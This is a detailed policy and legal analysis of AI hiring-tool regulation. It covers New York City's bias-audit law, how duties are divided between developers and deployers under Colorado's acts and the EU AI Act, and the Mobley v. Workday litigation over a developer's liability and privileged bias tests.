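New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using some automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result.

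Few audits are easy to find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study could not establish how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company uses a tool that the law covers.

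Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to an employer depends largely on how the employer describes its human review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules apply the law to employers that rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may decide that it needs no audit, even if it has never measured how much weight they give the score.

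Employers may also prefer a fine to publicity. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help a claimant bring a much larger discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. But one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city in order to comply with the law.

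The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its complaints system was working. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The difference between the two reviews is good evidence for having someone independent repeat a sample of checks, which is the job of the third line in a company.

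The published audits contain some useful warnings. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit reports many ratios for different groups and needs only one below 0.80 to count towards the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also covered many more audits.

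However, the figures are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected half of the men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to each group in turn and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. When they instead assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

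The law also lets employers pool their data, so an audit may include few or no decisions by the company that publishes it. When real data are scarce, auditors can use test data. Some of these audits used randomly generated scores, which do not reflect how the tool treats real applicants.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this cannot reliably detect bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if an employer interviews only people who score over 80, and 20 of the men and eight of the women do, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.40.

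Even an accurate audit of the résumé software's scores would not measure what recruiters do with them. It would show the software's ratio of 0.80, not the ratio of 0.70 after the recruiter's review. If she rejected every woman, the audit would still show 0.80. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool, the whole decision process or part of it. An auditor could measure the effect of the recruiter's review by also reporting each group's final invitation rate, using the decision log that the employer needs for its own monitoring.

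### Whether organisations carry out these steps

Government auditors offer better evidence on this than managers' own accounts, because they can inspect records. An audit of New York State agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024, found too little central guidance and oversight. It concluded that "guardrails" had not kept pace with the use of AI, which left agencies at risk of unequal services and decisions, according to Government Technology. A 2026 audit of New York City's government found that it relied on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That number may reflect better reporting, wider use or both. The city cannot assign an owner to a tool if it does not know an agency is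 using it.

Of the 26 private employers that answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using the tool or published a new report that the researchers did not find. These studies relied mainly on what employers publish, and the law does not require employers to publish anything about how their recruiters use the scores.

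## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

New York City's audit law places every duty on the employer, who may know the least about how the tool works. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that developers, who have no duties under the law, can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The employer may then have to commission an audit of software that neither it nor its auditor can examine. Colorado and the EU have instead tried to divide the duties between developers and deployers.

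### Grounds for assigning a duty

A duty can go to whoever controls the cause of the harm, has the relevant information, can prevent the harm most cheaply, profits from the activity or can afford to pay. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar test, based on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and "preventive capacity". It would keep the organisation that uses the tool mainly responsible, but would also consider how suppliers shape the risk.

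The table applies the first four grounds to four duties. The profit column shows which party gains from doing the work badly and so has the most reason to neglect it.

| Duty | Controls the cause | Has the information | Can prevent harm most cheaply | Profits from doing too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Developer | Developer knows the training data; deployer knows its applicants | Developer, because one test serves every customer | Developer, which can sell sooner |
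| Setting the cut-off | Deployer | Deployer knows its staffing; developer knows how reliable the scores are | Deployer, which can compare cut-offs in its own records | Deployer, which reads fewer files |
| Training reviewers | Deployer | Developer knows where the tool fails; deployer knows the job | Developer for the teaching material; deployer for the practice | Deployer, which saves paid hours |
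| Monitoring outcomes | Deployer for reviewers' decisions; developer for updates | Deployer sees final decisions; developer may see scores from many customers | Deployer for its own process; developer for rare faults | Both, because neither has to fix a fault that nobody has found |

The grounds conflict even for testing, where the case for making the developer responsible looks strongest. Suppose a thorough test costs $50,000 and the developer has 200 customers. Separate tests by every customer would cost $10 million, so it is much cheaper for the developer to test once. But the developer's results may not hold for the logistics company's applicants, whom only the company can observe. If each customer also spends $2,000 checking the system on its own applicants, the total is $450,000, and the testing covers both general faults and those specific to a customer's applicants.

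The party that controls the cut-off may not have the information needed to choose it well. The logistics company can choose between 50 and 60, but the developer may be the only one who knows that scores in that range predict almost nothing about people from shop management. If the software arrives with a default of 60 and most customers leave it there, the developer also has much of the control. A developer can teach recruiters about the tool's weaknesses, but it cannot give them seven minutes per résumé, and it has a commercial reason to understate those weaknesses.

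Developers and deployers both have to take part in monitoring because a single employer may have too few affected applicants to detect some faults. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 30% of suitable deaf applicants and 10% of other suitable applicants. A company with five suitable deaf applicants a year would expect one or two wrongful rejections among them and could not tell whether these were due to chance. Two hundred such customers would have 1,000 of these applicants a year, enough to make the difference obvious, but the developer would see it only if the customers pooled their results.

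Ability to pay is a poor guide to who should do any of this work. It would assign all four duties to the larger firm, which could be either the developer or the deployer, since a start-up may supply a bank and a multinational may supply a firm of five people. Profit is a better reason to make someone contribute to the cost. By spending two and a half minutes on each résumé from the 168 candidates above the cut-off, the logistics company saves 28 hours per vacancy compared with reading all 300 carefully. It could reasonably spend some of those hours checking the tool.

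When one party has control and another has the information, it usually makes sense to give the duty to the party with control and require the other to supply the information. For example, a developer can send its customer a test report, but the customer controls its recruiters' deadlines. This arrangement fails if nobody has produced the information, or if the party that holds it is allowed to keep it secret.

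### How responsibility gets lost among suppliers

Dividing duties is harder when more than two firms are involved. Résumé software may combine one firm's parser, which turns a document into a list of jobs and dates, with another firm's language model and a third firm's ranking system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this as a problem of "many hands". Building software from separate modules encourages each firm to take responsibility only for the part it controls and to overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

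Each firm also lacks information that the other has, since the model's maker does not see how recruiters use the scores and the employer does not see the training data. Warnings may also fail to reach the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says this is partly because suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and partly because some do not realise they have created a risk.

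Language models make this harder because a firm can use a system prompt, a standing set of instructions sent with each request, to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every firm in the chain can add its own instructions, often without the others knowing. Suppose the developer of the résumé software tells the model to "favour steady careers", and a recruitment agency later adds "prefer candidates available for long shifts". Each instruction might have little effect alone, but together they could lower the scores of many mothers, and neither firm would find this by testing only its own instruction.

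A system can be unfair even if every component passes a reasonable test. Suppose 1,000 suitable men and 1,000 suitable women apply for jobs through the same software. The résumé parser misses one job in 20% of résumés, at the same rate for men and women, so its maker reports no bias. The ranking system ignores a single career gap but rejects anyone with two. Its maker tests it on complete records, in which 100 of the men and 400 of the women have one gap and nobody has two. Everyone passes.

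When the employer combines the two products, each missed job looks like a gap. Among applicants who already had one gap, the software therefore rejects 20 men and 80 women. Women are four times as likely as men to be rejected because of a parsing error, but their selection rate is still 0.94 times men's, which would not trigger the four-fifths rule. Either maker could fix the fault, by reading résumés more accurately or by flagging uncertain gaps for a recruiter, but neither has a test result showing that it should.

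Sharma and Molamohammadi, who reviewed the research on hiring tools and the laws that govern them, go further and argue that even if all the firms cooperated, none could see enough to audit the combined system. That seems too pessimistic about detecting bias. An employer with a good decision log can find a gap in the final results without knowing anything about the parser. But the employer needs the suppliers' help to find out which component caused the gap, so the argument is persuasive on that point, particularly because suppliers update their components at different times. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may also hold applicant data that an auditor needs but that they are not obliged to share.

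An employer can therefore reasonably be responsible for noticing an unfair result, but it needs a way to make its suppliers investigate.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado first tried to divide these duties in Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in 2024. It would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact from using such a system. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. Sharma and Molamohammadi also note a duty to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes.

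The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes attempts to amend it over two years and three legislative sessions. Legislators introduced its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

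The new act replaces the general duty of care with duties to supply information and keep records. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly requires a developer to give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
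- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information that the deployer needs to explain an unfavourable decision.

The developer must also report important updates within a reasonable time. Both parties must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied, and deployers must notify the people they make decisions about. These duties cover tools that a developer sells or configures for decisions on employment, lending, housing and other listed subjects.

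The new act does not require anyone to test for bias, which is a serious weakness because it can reward a developer for not testing. Suppose two developers sell software that underrates people from shop management. The first tests its software, finds the fault and has to tell its customers, some of whom buy from the second developer instead. The second never tests, so it can truthfully say that it knows of no such limitation. The 2024 act could have applied to the second developer because it also covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

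In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they had done no testing. The department included neither requirement in its August draft of the rules. It suggested that developers explain how to monitor a tool, including by analysing combined data, but the act does not require deployers to follow those instructions.

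There are also good arguments for the change. Under the "reasonable care" standard, firms had to guess how much testing was enough, and Sharma and Molamohammadi found that the information needed for an impact assessment was still undefined. Officials can check whether a developer supplied a document more easily than whether the developer was careful. Discrimination remains unlawful under other statutes, and under the new act using an automated tool is no defence. A supporter could therefore argue that Colorado already banned discrimination, and that employers mainly lacked information about the tools they were buying.

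But other statutes mostly take effect after someone has been harmed and complains. A rejected applicant seldom knows her own score, let alone how other women were scored. If neither the developer nor the employer has to look for a pattern in the scores, the fault may continue for years before anyone can bring a case.

The 2024 act also faced federal opposition. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

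The new act also leaves gaps because it excludes tools that only summarise or organise information. If software wrote résumé summaries without scores, neither the developer nor the employer would have duties under the act, even if the summaries omitted women's experience more often than men's. The August draft of the rules treats an "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference that can bring a tool within the act, but this does not address omissions. Under the draft, "supervised 12 people for six years" would be a summary, while "limited leadership experience" might be an inference.

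The act also excludes technologies for fraud prevention. So although it covers eligibility for public benefits, it might not cover a risk model used to select families for fraud checks, as in the Dutch childcare affair.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

The act applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision, so the definition of that phrase determines whether anyone has duties. The tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it. In August the department proposed two ways to define a trivial factor. One counted only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" influence. The other also let an employer treat the output as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role.

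In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the looser version. The draft still presumes that an output about a person influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agreed with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in its guide to the August draft, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, says the same presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

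Crenshaw objects that this presumption treats agreement as influence and penalises a reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. Agreement is weak evidence of influence, since the judge's decisions in the Wisconsin bail trial usually matched the recommendation even when the judge could not see it. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the decision log. The employer could also hide the score in a random sample of cases and show whether decisions changed.

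The evidence the looser version accepts is more worrying. Under the August wording, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable reviewer had the authority to decide, examined substantial other information and reached a decision consistent with that information. In the Washington experiment, the résumés supported whichever qualified candidates people picked, yet people mostly followed even severely biased recommendations. An employer whose recruiters behaved the same way could argue that its tool had no material influence. The stricter version gave a better example of evidence, an independent judgement recorded before the reviewer saw the tool's output.

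Other disputes concern how many employers the act should cover. The trade association CCIA (2026) says that the act's threshold is much lower than California's, which requires a tool to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds that Colorado has no exemption for small organisations, while California's rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations instead asked for stronger rules.

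The rules also have to deal with chains of suppliers. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), introduced the "midstream developer", a firm that builds another firm's covered tool into its own product. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, notes that the act does not mention such firms. Under the draft, a midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. But under the act, a component's maker is not a developer if it does not actually know that another firm has built the component into a covered tool. A language-model company without that knowledge might therefore have no documents to supply, which would leave the midstream developer with nothing to pass on.

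The department also asked who should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. The grounds above suggest dividing these duties, because the agency can explain the score and monitor the shortlist, but only the employer can monitor whom it hires.

The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It held a public hearing on 26 October, and Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before the deadline. The Chamber asked for at least twelve more months. The department instead offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw says this promise would not bind it later.

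xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by suing over the 2024 act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was suspended. Colorado has replaced that act, and the new one was not yet in force, so it is unclear what the suspension means for 2027. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date, so employers cannot count on a delay.

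### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act makes the developer, which it calls the provider, responsible for most of the testing. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A provider of such a system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. It must also build in automatic logging, monitor the system after sale and write instructions that include, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

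A developer in the EU therefore cannot avoid these duties by choosing not to test. However, developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside inspector. A good result on the developer's data may also not hold in another workplace. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a system trained on one company's data that becomes biased when a company with different applicants uses it.

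Article 26 gives the deployer duties that depend on local control. Besides appointing suitable reviewers, it must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and, if it may put people's rights at risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

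These duties do not expressly include calculating selection rates. A deployer follows the provider's instructions when monitoring, so the provider needs to specify in them which results to compare and how large a gap to report. Six months of logs would cover only eight of the 16 vacancies the logistics company has each year, so the company should keep its logs longer if data protection law allows.

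Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to describe who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. The article covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores borrowers would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer such as the logistics company would not. The company would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26 requires it to use the provider's information for that.

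Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Moving the résumé software's cut-off from 60 to 50 should not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for customers to adjust it. Retraining the software on the company's past hires probably would, unless the provider had allowed for that in its assessment. The company could become a provider if its head of recruitment used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, because that would change the chatbot's purpose. Colorado treats this last case differently, because a firm that adapts a tool only for its own use does not become a developer there.

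The EU rule prevents a firm from escaping responsibility by changing a product after it leaves the maker. But it can give the new provider duties about training data it has never seen. To address this, Article 25 requires the original provider to share information and give technical access, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that ignores such a restriction on a chatbot could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents needed to carry them out.

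*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering which firm holds each layer of an AI system, from its computing power to the records of its conduct. Being registered as the system's owner would not by itself make a firm responsible for layers it cannot control. The register would help investigators find the right firm, but someone would have to keep it accurate as suppliers changed.

The EU has postponed its duties for these stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer that wants the information has to negotiate for it, although data protection and equality law already apply.

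### Duties and contract terms for the résumé case

Contracts have to fill the gaps that the laws leave. An employer can also use them to get information that the law may expect it to have. Colorado's interim draft presumes that a deployer knows the source of any personal data its supplier uses, according to Crenshaw, who calls this unworkable for firms with complicated supply chains. The presumption would give employers a strong reason to ask before they buy, but a small employer may have little power to insist on an answer. It could instead choose a developer that already offers the terms it needs, or negotiate through a trade association.

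The terms below divide work and information but do not shift legal losses, partly because Colorado's new act voids many clauses that do. The time limits are suggestions, and the company should have a lawyer check the terms against local law.

| Duty | Who performs it | Contract term that makes it workable |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software before sale and after each update | Developer | Developer supplies its method, sample sizes and results by sex, age and ethnicity, or states in writing that it did not test. It gives 30 days' notice of changes that affect scores, and the company can keep the old version while it checks the new one |
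| Test the software on the company's own vacancies | Compliance officer | Company can run invented résumés through the software and publish the results |
| Set the cut-off | Head of recruitment | Software has no default cut-off. Developer supplies error rates at several scores, and company receives every applicant's score, including those below the cut-off |
| Train reviewers and give them enough time | Head of recruitment | Developer supplies examples of wrongly scored résumés, a current list of known weaknesses, and reasons for each score that a recruiter can check against the résumé |
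| Monitor recommendations and final decisions | Compliance officer | Company can export the full log, keep it after the contract ends, and show it to auditors and regulators without the developer's consent, within data protection law |
| Investigate a gap that may come from the software | Developer | Developer reports the likely cause within 15 working days. Company sends selection rates for each group, without naming applicants or revealing anyone's ethnicity |
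| Find faults too rare for one customer to detect | Developer | Customers send group-level results every quarter, and developer warns all of them when it confirms a fault |
| Keep track of components | Developer | Developer lists its suppliers and any standing instructions that affect scores, passes on suppliers' warnings, and tests the combined system whenever a component changes |
| Suspend the software | Compliance officer | Company can switch off the scores at once, pays nothing while they are off, and keeps access to the original résumés |

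## Deciding who is liable when a decision discriminates

Laws and contracts can specify how developers and deployers should prevent discrimination, but if a decision still discriminates, a court may have to decide who is liable. Under US employment law, employers are ordinarily liable for their own decisions, whatever tools they use. They cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else, a rule that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) traces to a 1978 Supreme Court decision. Lenders are likewise liable for discrimination in their credit decisions.

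Having a human reviewer does not protect the employer from liability. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge one discriminatory step in a selection process even if the overall result is balanced. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), it held that an employer can be liable for a dismissal that a biased supervisor set in motion, even if someone else made the final decision using independent judgement. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay for the online edition of the Stanford Law Review, Chang (2026) extends that reasoning to a biased score that a recruiter approves.

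### What a claimant must prove

To prove intentional discrimination, an applicant has to show that the employer meant to treat her group worse. In California and the other western states under the same federal appeals court, proof that the employer knew its policy would harm the group is not enough.

An applicant who brings a disparate-impact claim does not have to prove intent, but she must show that a particular practice significantly disadvantaged her group before the employer has to justify it. Under Title VII, she can recover back pay and obtain a court order through such a claim, but compensatory and punitive damages require proof of intent.

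A single applicant can rarely show a significant disadvantage from what she knows. The logistics company invites 30% of men and 21% of women. If 200 men and 100 women apply for one post, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Over a year's 16 vacancies, it would almost never arise by chance, so she needs the company's records to make her case.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on a developer's liability began on 21 February 2023, according to Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen applications. He did not sue any of the employers. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every application had failed because the software discriminated by race, age and disability.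 He had sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested nobody had read it.

The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley file an amended one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and she held that a developer can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, who is not an agent because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

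Judge Lin rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. At this stage a judge has to assume that a claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's software had rejected Mobley or anyone else.

In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other people who might join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. The employer must have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. Workday said employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in that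 period. Far fewer people could join the claim, because that figure counts applications rather than people and includes applications from younger people and applications to employers that had not turned on the AI features.

The certification is conditional. It required little evidence, and Workday can ask the judge to undo it once the parties have exchanged more. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended it to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday bought in 2024.

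Workday denies that its software recommends applicants, screens them out or predicts how well they would do. It says that employers choose whether to turn on the AI features and can ignore the results. One feature compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. Judge Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, so a "low" match could count as a refusal to recommend. She deferred the question of whether employers' own preferences caused any disparity. Answering it would require records of the software's results alongside the employers' final decisions, broken down by age.

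### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination act allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have taken that view. Workday also argued that the California decision Judge Lin had relied on deferred to the EEOC, and that the Supreme Court had ended such deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). According to Chang, the court answered that the California decision did not depend on deference.

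In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing sums up the 6 March order on Workday's motion as "not much, carry on". On 27 March Workday asked for permission to appeal on the age question before trial, and Chang's essay, published in September, reports no outcome. A successful appeal could end the nationwide collective, which rests entirely on the age claim, without ending the race and disability claims.

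Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lin, at a hearing on 15 June, called the argument "odd" for a company based in California. She said it would make Workday subject to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. Her ruling later that month was mixed. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* says that one claimant could not add a claim that went beyond the changes she had permitted. Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, reports that Workday still faces claims of disability discrimination and of violating California employment law.

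No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday is liable. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, within the next few years.

### Arguments over the agent theory

Employers are already liable, so holding a developer liable as their agent needs further justification. Judge Lin asked Workday to imagine a developer that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not know this, so they would have no intent to discriminate. Unless the developer were liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

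An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its tool does, so the gap in that example does not arise in Mobley's remaining claims. The better argument for suing the developer in his case is that someone rejected by the same software at 100 companies would otherwise have to sue 100 employers, each with a small part of the evidence.

Workday argued that the words "any agent" in the statutes make employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Judge Lin distinguished that case because supervisors have limited resources and work under their employer's close control.

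Control is also the hardest problem for the theory. Under judge-made common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Judge Lin treated employers' lack of tight control over Workday's tools as a reason to hold Workday liable, but that lack of control also makes Workday look less like an agent and more like an independent contractor.

Chang replies that a right to control is enough even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch off features, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. The reply is reasonable, but customers have similar rights over most business software, so such a right cannot by itself distinguish Workday from a spreadsheet maker.

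Chang decides whether a software provider is an agent by how much weight its software has in the decision. A developer whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is an agent. The supplier of a candidate database without scores is not, and neither is the publisher of a free model that an employer runs itself. Where software makes recommendations to a recruiter, the developer's status depends on whether the recruiter makes the decision herself or merely approves the software's recommendations.

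Chang would treat a recommendation that recruiters "almost never override" as equivalent to an automatic rejection. Like the presumption in Colorado's draft rules, this test is weak because agreement alone does not show that a tool influenced anyone. It also makes a developer's liability depend on conditions the developer does not control. If the logistics company shortens its recruiters' deadline, they may start to follow every score, and the developer may become an agent without changing its software.

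Some companies may object that such liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades, and that contracts can spread the cost. The comparison is imperfect because one fault in popular software can affect thousands of employers at once, which increases the developer's potential liability but also the harm the law is meant to prevent.

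California adopted regulations in October 2025 that similarly treat as an agent anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Chang calls Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers "three independent drafters" and takes their agreement as strong evidence for the theory. They are hardly independent, since California completed its regulations after the 2024 order and Mobley's lawyers are paid to argue his side.

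Claimants can sometimes avoid the question of who is liable for discrimination by suing under other laws. In January 2026 a group sued Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under federal and California laws on companies that compile reports about people. Those laws do not require claimants to prove that the software treated one group worse than another.

### Bias tests that claimants cannot see

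A ruling on evidence may affect other cases sooner than the agent theory does. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its internal bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps lawyers' communications with their clients confidential. Workday had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The data remained protected even though a public "AI Fact Sheet" mentioned that Workday tests for bias.

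The claimants also failed to get employers' data on applicants from Workday. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The contract lets Workday release data under a court order, and in 2025 Judge Lin thought this would probably allow Workday to identify people to notify. Judge Beeler later held that this exception did not give Workday control of the data. Some of the outside parties that the claimants had subpoenaed said the claimants should ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

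The claimants did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce and to documents about its duties as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these documents may show whether it knew about possible disparities.

Legal privilege can make a firm more willing to test for bias, because a bad result is less likely to become evidence against it. But the firm can be confident of this protection only if it keeps the test within its legal department. A developer may lose the protection by sending the results to its customers, who need them to choose a cut-off and train their recruiters. The ruling therefore favours private tests over shared ones, which are more useful. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers.

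Suppose a developer learns from a privileged test that its résumé software passes 60% of suitable men and 48% of suitable women. Colorado's act would ordinarily require the developer to disclose this known limitation. Privilege normally protects what a client and lawyer say to each other, not the facts they discuss. But the act also protects information that other laws shield from disclosure, so the developer could argue that it may keep the finding secret.

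A claimant then has to repeat the testing. She can subpoena employers one by one and pay an expert to analyse their records, or send invented résumés through the software if she can get access. If she cannot get enough data to show a disparity, she may lose even though the software discriminated.

An employer can limit the problem by calculating selection rates every quarter as an ordinary business task and separately asking its lawyers what the results mean for its legal position. A claimant could probably obtain the quarterly figures, but recruiters and managers could act on them. Other courts may rule differently, since Judge Beeler ruled on one company's account of its own tests. In *AI Governance*, Favro contrasts the ruling with earlier decisions on privilege and AI.

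### Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities

Colorado's 2026 act addresses the developer's liability directly, so a claimant there would not need to rely on the word "agent". Under section 6-1-1707, either a developer or a deployer may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws for a decision that an automated tool materially influenced. The court must divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's separate duties on documents, notices and review, usually after giving the firm 60 days to correct the violation.

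The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. If the logistics company buys software for ranking job applicants and uses it to choose which staff to dismiss, the company is liable for any resulting discrimination and the developer is not. But if the developer had also advertised the software for dismissals, it could be liable.

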